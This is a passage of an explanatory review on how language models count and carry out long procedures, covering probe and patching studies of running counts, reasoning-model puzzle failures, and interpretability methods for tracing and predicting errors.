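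They also tested whether the model builds on this number by replacing its internal states for the first few items of one list with those for the last few items of another. Suppose a list has six apples, and the first two receive the states of the fourth and fifth apples from a five-apple list. If the model starts afresh, it should answer 6. If it continues from the inserted count, the four remaining apples should bring it from 5 to 9. When the question came before the list and two items were replaced, the model continued from the inserted count, with an effect of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a complete change to the predicted answer. When the question came after the list, the effect was only 0.16. The evidence for a running count is therefore strong mainly when the model reads the question before the list.

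Part of the running count is stored at the commas. In lists of different fruits, researchers could read the count clearly from the states of the items only for the first few, but they could still read it from the states of the commas after that. When they gave every comma the state of the first one, performance collapsed, even though all the items were still there. This fits the strong effect of the separator on counting capacity, since a model that relies on commas should do worse with a separator it rarely sees in lists.

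When a list contained two apples, three oranges and then four more apples, the counter restarted after the oranges, so its final count of apples was 4. It did not restart when the interruption was only one item. The counter therefore also predicts a specific error: a model that takes its answer from the final count in this list will say 4 instead of 6.

Hasani and colleagues suggest that the number of layers limits counting, because larger numbers became readable only in deeper layers. The numbers 1 to 9 appeared between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28. If each further number required the same extra depth, this model would run out of layers at a count of about 18. That estimate seems too low as a general rule, given a median capacity of 50 across models. Depth also doesn't have to limit counting, since in theory a single layer can add up contributions from every position.

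### A correct count behind a wrong answer

If models keep a running count, they must lose it or fail to use it when they miscount short lists. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Probes could read the count in the models that failed as well as in those that succeeded.

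Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to an MLP layer 85% to 93% of the way through each failing model. Llama 3.2 3B is a clear case of readout failure, because the logit lens ranked the correct answer, 10, first in layers 24 and 25 before the MLP in layer 26 moved 14 back to first place. In Llama 3.2 1B, the MLP in layer 14 changed the leading number from one wrong answer, 12, to another, 8. Switching off the responsible layer changed the wrong answer, which shows that the layer affects the answer but not that the model would otherwise have been right. With commas between the words, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B both counted correctly.

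The probes could be detecting the length of the list rather than the number of apples, because when all the items are identical words, each extra item makes the prompt one token longer. Qwen2.5 3B may rely on length too. It correctly counted ten apples, but still answered 10 when one of the ten words was "banana". Dai and Fan's sequences with distractors avoid this problem because the count and the length vary separately.

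*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why a model might represent a count internally but fail to output it. In its last step, a model scores each token, including each digit, by comparing its final internal state with a stored vector for that token. A change in the state raises a digit's score only if it points partly in the direction of that digit's vector. In the models Garcia studied, the direction that represents the count was nearly at right angles to all the digit vectors, with a cosine of at most 0.032, so changing the state along that direction would hardly affect which digit the model outputs.

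However, the near-right angle between the count direction and the digit vectors may not cause the errors. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to the digit vectors. Later layers can also convert a count into a form that the output step can use. Extra training of the attention layers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 7% to 83%, but the count direction in layer 2 was still nearly perpendicular to the digit vectors, so a model can count well with this geometry. Retraining only the digit vectors helped when the model had to choose among the digits, but the model got no answers right when it could write freely, so these vectors can't be the only cause of the errors.

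The probes also don't show that the model had finished counting. Garcia's probes averaged the states at the words to be counted, whereas the output step uses only the state at the last token. The probes already predicted the count very well (R² = 0.98) at the earliest layer tested, where the model has done very little processing.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and trained a probe to read the count from the model's internal state at the point where it answers. On lists of common words, the probe recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the wrong answers. A probe trained on shuffled counts succeeded only about 7% of the time. The models nevertheless made different mistakes from one another, as the table shows for lists of common words.

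| Model | Correct | Share of errors that were too low | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 46% | A nearby even number for an odd count |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 94% | A nearby even number for an odd count |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% | 8, 9 or 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 99% | Too low |

Qwen2.5 32B got every list of ten items right but only 5% of lists of eleven. A general decline in attention as lists grow would lower accuracy steadily, so it can't explain this sudden drop. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item, so splitting items into more tokens doesn't explain the drop either.

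The same kind of mistake can have different causes in different models. A change to a late MLP layer corrected 20% of Qwen's errors on odd counts but only about 5% of Gemma's.

Reading the count with a probe also doesn't help predict which lists a model will get wrong. In Ait Hou and colleagues' data, the probe was about as accurate on lists the model got wrong as on those it got right. Qwen2.5 32B was wrong on 29.6% of the lists, and the probe was right on 92.3%. The probe was right and the model wrong on 25.2% of the lists, close to the 27.3% expected if the two were unrelated. An explanation of the errors has to identify what happens to the count on its way to the output, and why this happens at 11 but not at 10.

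### When the count itself is lost

In Dai and Fan's experiments on six open models, a probe could read the count at the last token of the prompt in every layer they examined, but the count the probe found there did not determine the answer. When they changed the state along the probe's direction, the answer almost always stayed the same. When they replaced the whole state with one from another prompt, the answer did change, even if they then reset the readable count to its old value. These results complicate the idea that models represent the right count but fail to output it.

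This weakens every diagnosis of counting errors that rests on probes alone, but the model may still have a usable count. When Dai and Fan shifted the count at all the item positions, starting in the middle layers, the answers of three models moved in the intended direction. The other three models did not respond. In a further test on three models, they replaced the states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a list of a different length. One model then continued from the other list's count in 10 of 13 cases, another in 9 of 20 and the third in 7 of 18. Like the experiments by Hasani and colleagues, this suggests that at least some models use a count that is spread over the items.

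Beyond a model's counting capacity, the signs of a usable count weaken.

| Measurement | Up to the counting capacity | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count from a probe in an early layer | 69% to 96% of cases | No reliable exact reading in any layer |
| Rise in the early reading per added item, relative to the normal rise | 100% | 30% to 50% in five models, 6% in the sixth |
| Reading in the last layer as items are added | Rises | Falls |
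| Change in the answer per item of shift, in the three models that responded | 0.2 to 0.5 | At most 0.1 |

Models can therefore fail in two ways. On short lists, the exact count is often readable inside the model, but the model still gives a wrong answer, as when a late MLP layer in Llama 3.2 3B replaced 10 with 14. On lists beyond the counting capacity, only a rough estimate of the list's length remains, so even a perfect output step could not recover the exact number. The studies that found a correct count behind wrong answers used lists of at most 15 items, so they don't conflict with Dai and Fan's finding about much longer lists.

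The flattened probe readings beyond the boundary are incomplete evidence for loss at large counts, because the probes were fitted to shorter lists. Ait Hou and colleagues found that their probes failed on counts outside the range used to fit them, so the flattening could partly reflect a limit of the probe. Shifting the count gives better evidence because it measures the effect on the model's answer, but results are available for only three models.

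There is also no fixed number of items at which one kind of failure gives way to the other. In Shan and colleagues' task, where the records are scattered through a long text, the count was already inexact below ten. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, a regression on its internal states could estimate the running count well (R² = 0.91), but the errors were large enough that rounding the estimate would give the exact number only about half the time. Classifying the states directly by count was right in 46% of cases. Switching off the attention heads that gather the records changed the answer by an average of 55% of the true count, compared with 4% for randomly chosen heads. A model can therefore lose the exact count of eight records in a long text even if it can count eight identical letters without error.

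## Models that write out their reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can spread its work over many forward passes, using the text to store intermediate results. When asked about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, a model can write "John Lennon" first. The next forward pass receives the name as input at the first layer, so the name can't arrive too late for the layers that look up marriages.

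Writing out the reasoning also creates new ways to fail. Suppose a model has to add up a hundred numbers. One wrong addition makes every later total wrong, even if the model makes no other mistake. The model could also carry out a bad plan perfectly, such as adding the numbers in groups that leave some out. Mistakes already in the text can make further mistakes more likely, because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began.

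### Puzzles that grow one piece at a time

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks. The researchers measured complexity by the number of pieces, which determines the fewest moves needed to solve the puzzle.

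| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size n | Size at which accuracy began to collapse | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | no simple formula | 3 pairs | 11 |

The main comparison tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This decline was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.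 Putting the solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping didn't help.

The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. On the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude made about 100 correct moves before its first error, roughly a tenth of the solution. On River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 trips, it made an error after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They therefore use the move count only to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

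Even within one puzzle, a constant chance of error per move doesn't fit the results. With eight disks, Claude's first wrong move typically came around move 40. If every move had a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong, Claude would get all 31 moves for five disks right in only 46% of attempts, but it solved that size almost every time. Its first wrong move also came earlier with twelve disks than with ten. The rule for choosing a move is the same at every size, so these differences may arise because the model used different procedures at different sizes, as Raju and Netrapalli guessed about Gemini's addition.

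### What survives the replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) makes three objections. The first is that long solutions can exceed output limits. At ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models also ended their lists of moves early with a remark about length. But the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early because their estimates of how much they could write were wrong.

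That would explain unfinished lists, but not a wrong move at step 40. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models worked on Tower of Hanoi with a budget of 30,000 tokens and never used it up, so the token limit was not their main obstacle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, always continuing from the latest position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

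Lawsen's second objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a three-seat boat. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes and point out that their models already failed at three pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same period, had little trouble with two-seat boats, the kind used for three pairs. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 trips. The four-seat version has a simple repeating solution in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back, so no actor is ever without their own agent. Gemini did worst with three seats and four or five pairs, where the model has to search for a solution.

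The third objection concerns the form of the answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could state the rule, perhaps because programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks. But the puzzle tested whether they could follow the rule themselves for hundreds of moves, and Lawsen's result doesn't show that because the program generates the moves.

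Random sampling of tokens doesn't explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles when it always picked its most probable token, but 18% of them with random sampling. So the models of early 2025 did fail to carry out a procedure they knew, well within their output limits. But the replies do undermine the broader claim that reasoning models collapse at a certain complexity, because the complexity at which they collapse depends on the puzzle and the model.

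In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the collapse came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but the article gives no test results for this. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could still solve Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. On a water-measuring puzzle with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level, and no model solved the fifth.

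### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple experiments had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed in executing it. Their running-total task isolates execution by giving the model both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the number for each word).

Accuracy on individual turns could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's own errors. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models lost less accuracy by turn 100, and the largest were still almost perfect. When some were wrong, even the largest models did worse, and their accuracy fell further with more errors.

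Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons why the reasoning versions of Qwen3 don't have this problem. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. The second is that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they start each turn fresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second reason.

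This protection covers mistakes from earlier turns, but not necessarily those made earlier in the same chain of thought. On the hardest puzzles, Claude often reached a wrong solution early in its reasoning and kept it. *AhaPro* (2026) compares the first and last answers within each chain of thought on 400 rebus puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 11.9% of its wrong first answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 3.1%. A rebus offers little to check an answer against, so the correction rate could be higher in arithmetic.

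A model's written record can also go wrong without any arithmetic error. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that inserting blocks of text into a long task disrupted a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step, but did far less damage to the work within each step.

Reasoning helps most when a model has to do many steps in a single turn. Without written steps, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 got sums of up to 2,176 steps right at least 80% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so for sums of up to 432 steps. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900. Sinha and colleagues note that a sum can in theory be worked out in parallel, so models could manage fewer steps on tasks that have to be done in order.

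### Hard steps and bad plans

Errors can also be concentrated in a few steps. *LEAD* retests models on two of the Apple puzzles, putting the solution strategy in the prompt and calling the model separately for each move. Each call includes the current position but not the earlier moves, so earlier mistakes can't influence the model through the text. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's chance of error was low and fairly even across moves, at most 8% with up to twelve disks. On Checker Jumping, it almost never erred on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time.

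The table shows how often o4-mini solved Checker Jumping. Voting has the model choose each move repeatedly until one option leads by three votes. LEAD also has the model predict several moves ahead when its answers disagree, and combines predictions made from neighbouring positions.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
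| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting should correct independent errors, so its failure at 13 checkers suggests a fault in how the model handles particular positions. The hard positions mostly differed between models, so they aren't just the difficult parts of the puzzle. This is consistent with an internal strategy that works on most inputs but not all, although nobody has looked inside the models to find out what distinguishes those positions.

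GPT-5.2 with this method solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, or 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The accuracy of the models the Apple researchers tested had collapsed at 24 moves. The difference shows how much a different way of organising the work can increase the number of moves a model can get right, but it doesn't measure progress between models, because GPT-5.2 had much more help.

Breaking a task into single moves doesn't help if the plan is wrong. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents reasoning one step at a time make short-sighted choices early and rarely recover, even in environments without randomness. They recover much more often when they compare the later consequences of each choice.

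ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two opposite faults in how newer models play games whose rules they have to discover. Opus 4.7 wrongly decided that one game had a timer and played accordingly. In another game, GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that objects were mirrored, but kept considering other ideas, such as Tetris and Pong, and never acted on the right one.

More reasoning may not improve the choices models make during long tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests choices where the better option depends on work that comes later. Accuracy was lower when that work was further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models wrote the most on the questions they answered worst, whereas the models in the Apple study reduced their effort on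 the hardest problems.

### The structure of right and wrong chains

Written reasoning often doesn't show how the model got its answer, which makes such faults harder to find. Quanta Magazine describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had hardly any effect on the answer. In another experiment, replacing a model's correct reasoning with irrelevant text didn't make the model worse at a formal reasoning task. The written reasoning can still help to predict errors.

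Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, read 1,080 answers from six reasoning models to questions that require facts from several documents. The most persistent fault was using more documents than the question needed. Larger models made fewer mistakes on simple questions but still took many irrelevant steps on complex ones.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the structure of a chain of thought reveals errors without its content. The researchers collected chains from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on difficult science questions. A program cut each chain into steps, and a language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on, producing a graph with steps as points and dependencies as arrows. The researchers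 then trained a small network to predict from the graph, without the text, whether the final answer was right.

| Model | Length of the chain only | Earlier method using trees | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

For correct chains, the network relied most on the first fifth to quarter of the steps, where the models mostly restated the problem and planned. For incorrect chains, it relied more on middle steps that combined many earlier results. Steps that came before something they depended on were somewhat more likely to contain an error. But using the graph, the network detected fewer than 8% of the false statements within steps.

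These are associations, and the gain over length alone is modest. The importance scores show what the small network used, not what caused the language model's error. Question difficulty could account for much of the pattern, because harder questions require combining more results and models get them wrong more often. A causal test would change a chain's structure while keeping the question the same, for example by making the model combine two results at a time instead of six.

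### Inside an agent that invents buttons

Errors are even harder to trace in agents, because each action changes what the model sees next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues traced one kind of error in Qwen2.5-7B as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but in 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list. For example, when it had to find a car on a dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

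A probe could often predict these errors before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it gave the invented one a higher risk score 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the model by shifting its internal state along a probe's direction as it began to name the page element. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If these rates held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 33% to about 10%.

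However, the researchers couldn't find the mechanism behind the errors. They strengthened some attention heads and weakened some MLP layers, but the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. Patching confirmed that the list of actions affects the choice, but didn't show which part of the list causes the errors. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before and could still get it from its history when the researchers scrambled the list. So the source of the information changed from step to step.

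When the researchers changed only the layout of the list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect, so the direction must partly reflect the prompt's format. The study covers one small model and one type of error, so it can't show whether larger agents fail in the same way. But it shows that researchers can correct many errors without knowing how they arise, and that such a correction may stop working after a minor change.

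### Where the limit is now

In November 2026, METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Models have also solved famous open problems, including proving that VP ≠ VNP. These results rule out the strong claim that brittle internal strategies prevent models from doing long and difficult work.

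They don't show that the strategies have become general algorithms. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models mostly recombine patterns from examples of reasoning, and that training can extend how far this works when a program can check the answers. Outside software also often catches mistakes by running the model's code or checking its proofs. On this view, a model can get very far with heuristics if it produces enough good steps and something filters out the bad ones. Bubeck objects that OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, through its own chain of thought, without a proof checker. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that chain, so outsiders can't use the chain to settle how the model reasons.

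A model's ability to notice and undo mistakes now matters more than the number of steps alone. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which each event must set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a tool for running and editing code. Models have no such help finding mistakes when they count a long row of identical letters, and reasoning did not improve the typical model's results on that task.

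## Can the mechanisms account for errors and predict them?

Researchers usually look for a circuit by studying how a model gets answers right, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. A circuit found this way may leave out the parts of the model that cause mistakes. The usual tests can fail to reveal this because they average over many prompts, most of which the model answers correctly.

### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

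*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with the full model separately on the prompts the model got right and the ones it got wrong. Its main example is a well-known name-completion task, tested on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. One prompt reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and the correct next word is "Sara". The researchers recorded which of the two names the model ranked higher.

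GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. A program that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

The circuits came close to doing that. The table shows how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model when the researchers replaced everything outside it with averages. Other researchers had assembled one of the circuits by hand from 26 attention heads, and automatic search methods found the rest.

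| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Right, matched for margin | Wrong, matched for margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right name instead. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the errors, more than any of these circuits did. The circuits found by automatic methods missed most errors, even though those methods were designed to match the full model's output, right or wrong.

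One possible reason is that when the model makes an error, it tends to prefer the wrong name by only a tiny margin, so almost any change to its internals could reverse the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had a similarly small margin. For these pairs, shown in the last two columns of the table, the gap shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points for EAP-IG but stayed near 80 points for the other circuits, so small margins explain only a small part of the gap.

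The mechanisms explain more of the errors in some other tasks. On difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80% of the model's right answers and 55% of its errors. Among answers with similar margins, it reproduced only 47% of the right ones. With Gemma 2 2B on easier questions, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points between right answers and errors remained at three circuit sizes.

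Circuits can also reproduce errors about as well as correct answers. In another task, a four-layer model had to pick which of 14 candidates was the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and it got 35% of the prompts wrong. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69% of these errors and 66% of the correct answers. This model provides many more errors for finding circuits than GPT-2 small, which got only 135 of the 13,000 prompts available for that purpose wrong.

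But the rarity of errors is only part of the problem. Gemma got 38% of the difficult science questions used in the circuit search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80% of the right answers and only 54% of the errors.

In a follow-up on the name task, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of errors in the search to half of the total. Agreement on errors rose from 9% to 37%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 prompts, that would mean reproducing about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

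### How the omitted heads change the answer

A more targeted approach worked better. Zhang and colleagues started with the hand-assembled circuit and searched for omitted attention heads that would help it reproduce the model's errors. They chose 63 additions, each restoring one head at one position in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, and shifting the original circuit's scores towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

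The additions recovered 137 errors, which the researchers then traced. In the original circuit, some heads copy a name to the output, while others, called inhibition heads, make them less likely to copy the name that appears twice. In the hospital example, the inhibition heads should keep the model from answering "Courtney". But the restored heads brought in information about the object, "bone", which changed the inhibition heads' output, and the copying heads then copied "Courtney".

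Patching supports this explanation. Inserting only the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When the researchers replaced the information about the object with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object, 107 of the answers became correct. They don't know which property of the object matters. The restored heads also changed how the model represented the correct name, which made the copying heads less likely to copy it. Inserting this change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

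The model has a method for the task, but irrelevant context interferes with it and causes these errors, so they aren't random. A circuit that leaves out the context can't show this interference. The study doesn't explain why errors become more common on larger tasks, because every prompt contains two names and the correct answer is always one of them.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Explaining a past error doesn't tell a user whether to trust a new answer. The simplest guide is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a known mechanism is a better guide, especially when inputs differ from familiar ones. The experiments mainly use Llama 3 8B.

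Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model produced an answer through the mechanism that normally leads to correct answers. In the name task, the model works out whether the answer is the first or second name, then outputs the name in that position. The researchers first locate the part of the residual stream that encodes the position by training a search method to find directions that, when replaced, change the answer as the mechanism predicts.

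Suppose the model reads the prompt about Sara and Courtney and answers "Sara". The check then has four steps:

1. Save the part of the internal state that holds the position. It should mean "first".
2. Take a prompt that the model has already answered correctly, such as "Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is the second name, Anna.
3. Insert the saved position into the model's run on this prompt. If it means "first", the answer should change to "Tom".
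4. Repeat this with other prompts and calculate the score:

score = number of prompts with the expected answer / number of prompts tried

If 19 of 20 prompts give the expected answer, the score is 0.95. A score of 0.55 would suggest that the model reached "Sara" in some other way, so the answer is less trustworthy.

The check can take the expected position from the model's own answer, so it doesn't require knowing the right one. But if the model clearly stored "second" and answered "Courtney", the check would give that wrong answer a high score. Taking the position from the prompt avoids this problem but requires already knowing the right answer.

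The other method, value probing, takes less compute because it needs no runs on other prompts. The researchers train a classifier to read the stored position and use the classifier's confidence as the score. If the classifier assigns 99% probability to "first", the answer counts as safe, while 55% would be a warning.

Huang and colleagues used five tasks: completing names, judging whether a price lies between two limits (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions from 57 fields (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). They developed each predictor on ordinary prompts and then changed the prompts in two ways per task. The table shows one change for each task. Each score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

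| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Name completion | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| RAVEL | Different solved examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
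| MMLU | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP | Reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation appears mainly when the inputs change. On ordinary price questions, a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. The probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed. The probe had probably learned signs of error specific to the familiar prompts, whereas counterfactual simulation tests information the model uses to get the answer.

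However, some quantities in early layers that strongly affected the answer were poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these quantities correctly whether or not it later makes a mistake. Predicting an error therefore requires a quantity from the step that fails or a later one.

The method also requires a known mechanism. For MMLU, researchers know little more than how the model selects one of the lettered options, because questions about law and algebra have little else in common. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for the model's confidence.

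None of the changes added steps to the task. A price question still required two comparisons, and a name prompt still had one answer. The results show that the warnings can still work when the wording or format changes, but not that they would work for longer chains of reasoning.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internals can reveal how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of input before it produces any answers. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are valid.

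The training data was consistent with two rules. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so closing brackets can't outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The rules give different answers for "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested.

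The researchers then used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that track violations of the nesting rule. For example, "())" breaks both rules, and its closing brackets outnumber its opening ones at the third position, so such a head would give that position more or less attention than the others. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules give different answers.

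The violation-tracking heads didn't always help models follow the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend evenly, models with one type of violation-tracking head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but models with a much more common type got better. Having the more common type predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though those heads interfered with it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. A similar attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but removing the pattern hardly changed the models' behaviour.

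This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. But they ranked individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same task. An attention pattern that tends to develop along with a rule can reveal which rule a model has learned, even if the model doesn't need the pattern.

Comparing models like this is hard with commercial systems, because developers don't train hundreds of versions of a frontier model. Li and colleagues also knew both candidate rules in advance. Their new strings were no longer than the training strings, so the study doesn't test whether attention patterns can predict how a model handles longer inputs. It does show that two models with near-perfect scores on familiar inputs can differ internally in ways that predict their behavior on unfamiliar ones.

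### Checking each step of written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a user could check each step instead of only the final answer. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* by using a graph to represent the model's internal computation for each step, such as "14 + 7 = 21". Banfi and colleagues also used graphs to detect errors, but theirs represented how written steps depend on one another.

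The method has four stages:

1. **Make the model easier to read.** The researchers replace each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a substitute trained to give nearly the same output. It has 131,072 features, each meant to respond to something recognisable, but at most 128 are active at once.
2. **Build the graph.** Starting from the most probable next tokens at the end of a step, a program works backwards to find which features and input tokens influenced them. The result is called an attribution graph, and its arrows show how strongly each part influenced another.
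3. **Summarise the graph.** The program keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence. It then calculates figures such as the number of active features, how strongly they respond, which layers they are in and how closely they are connected.
4. **Classify the step.** A classifier trained on labelled steps uses these figures to estimate whether the step is wrong.

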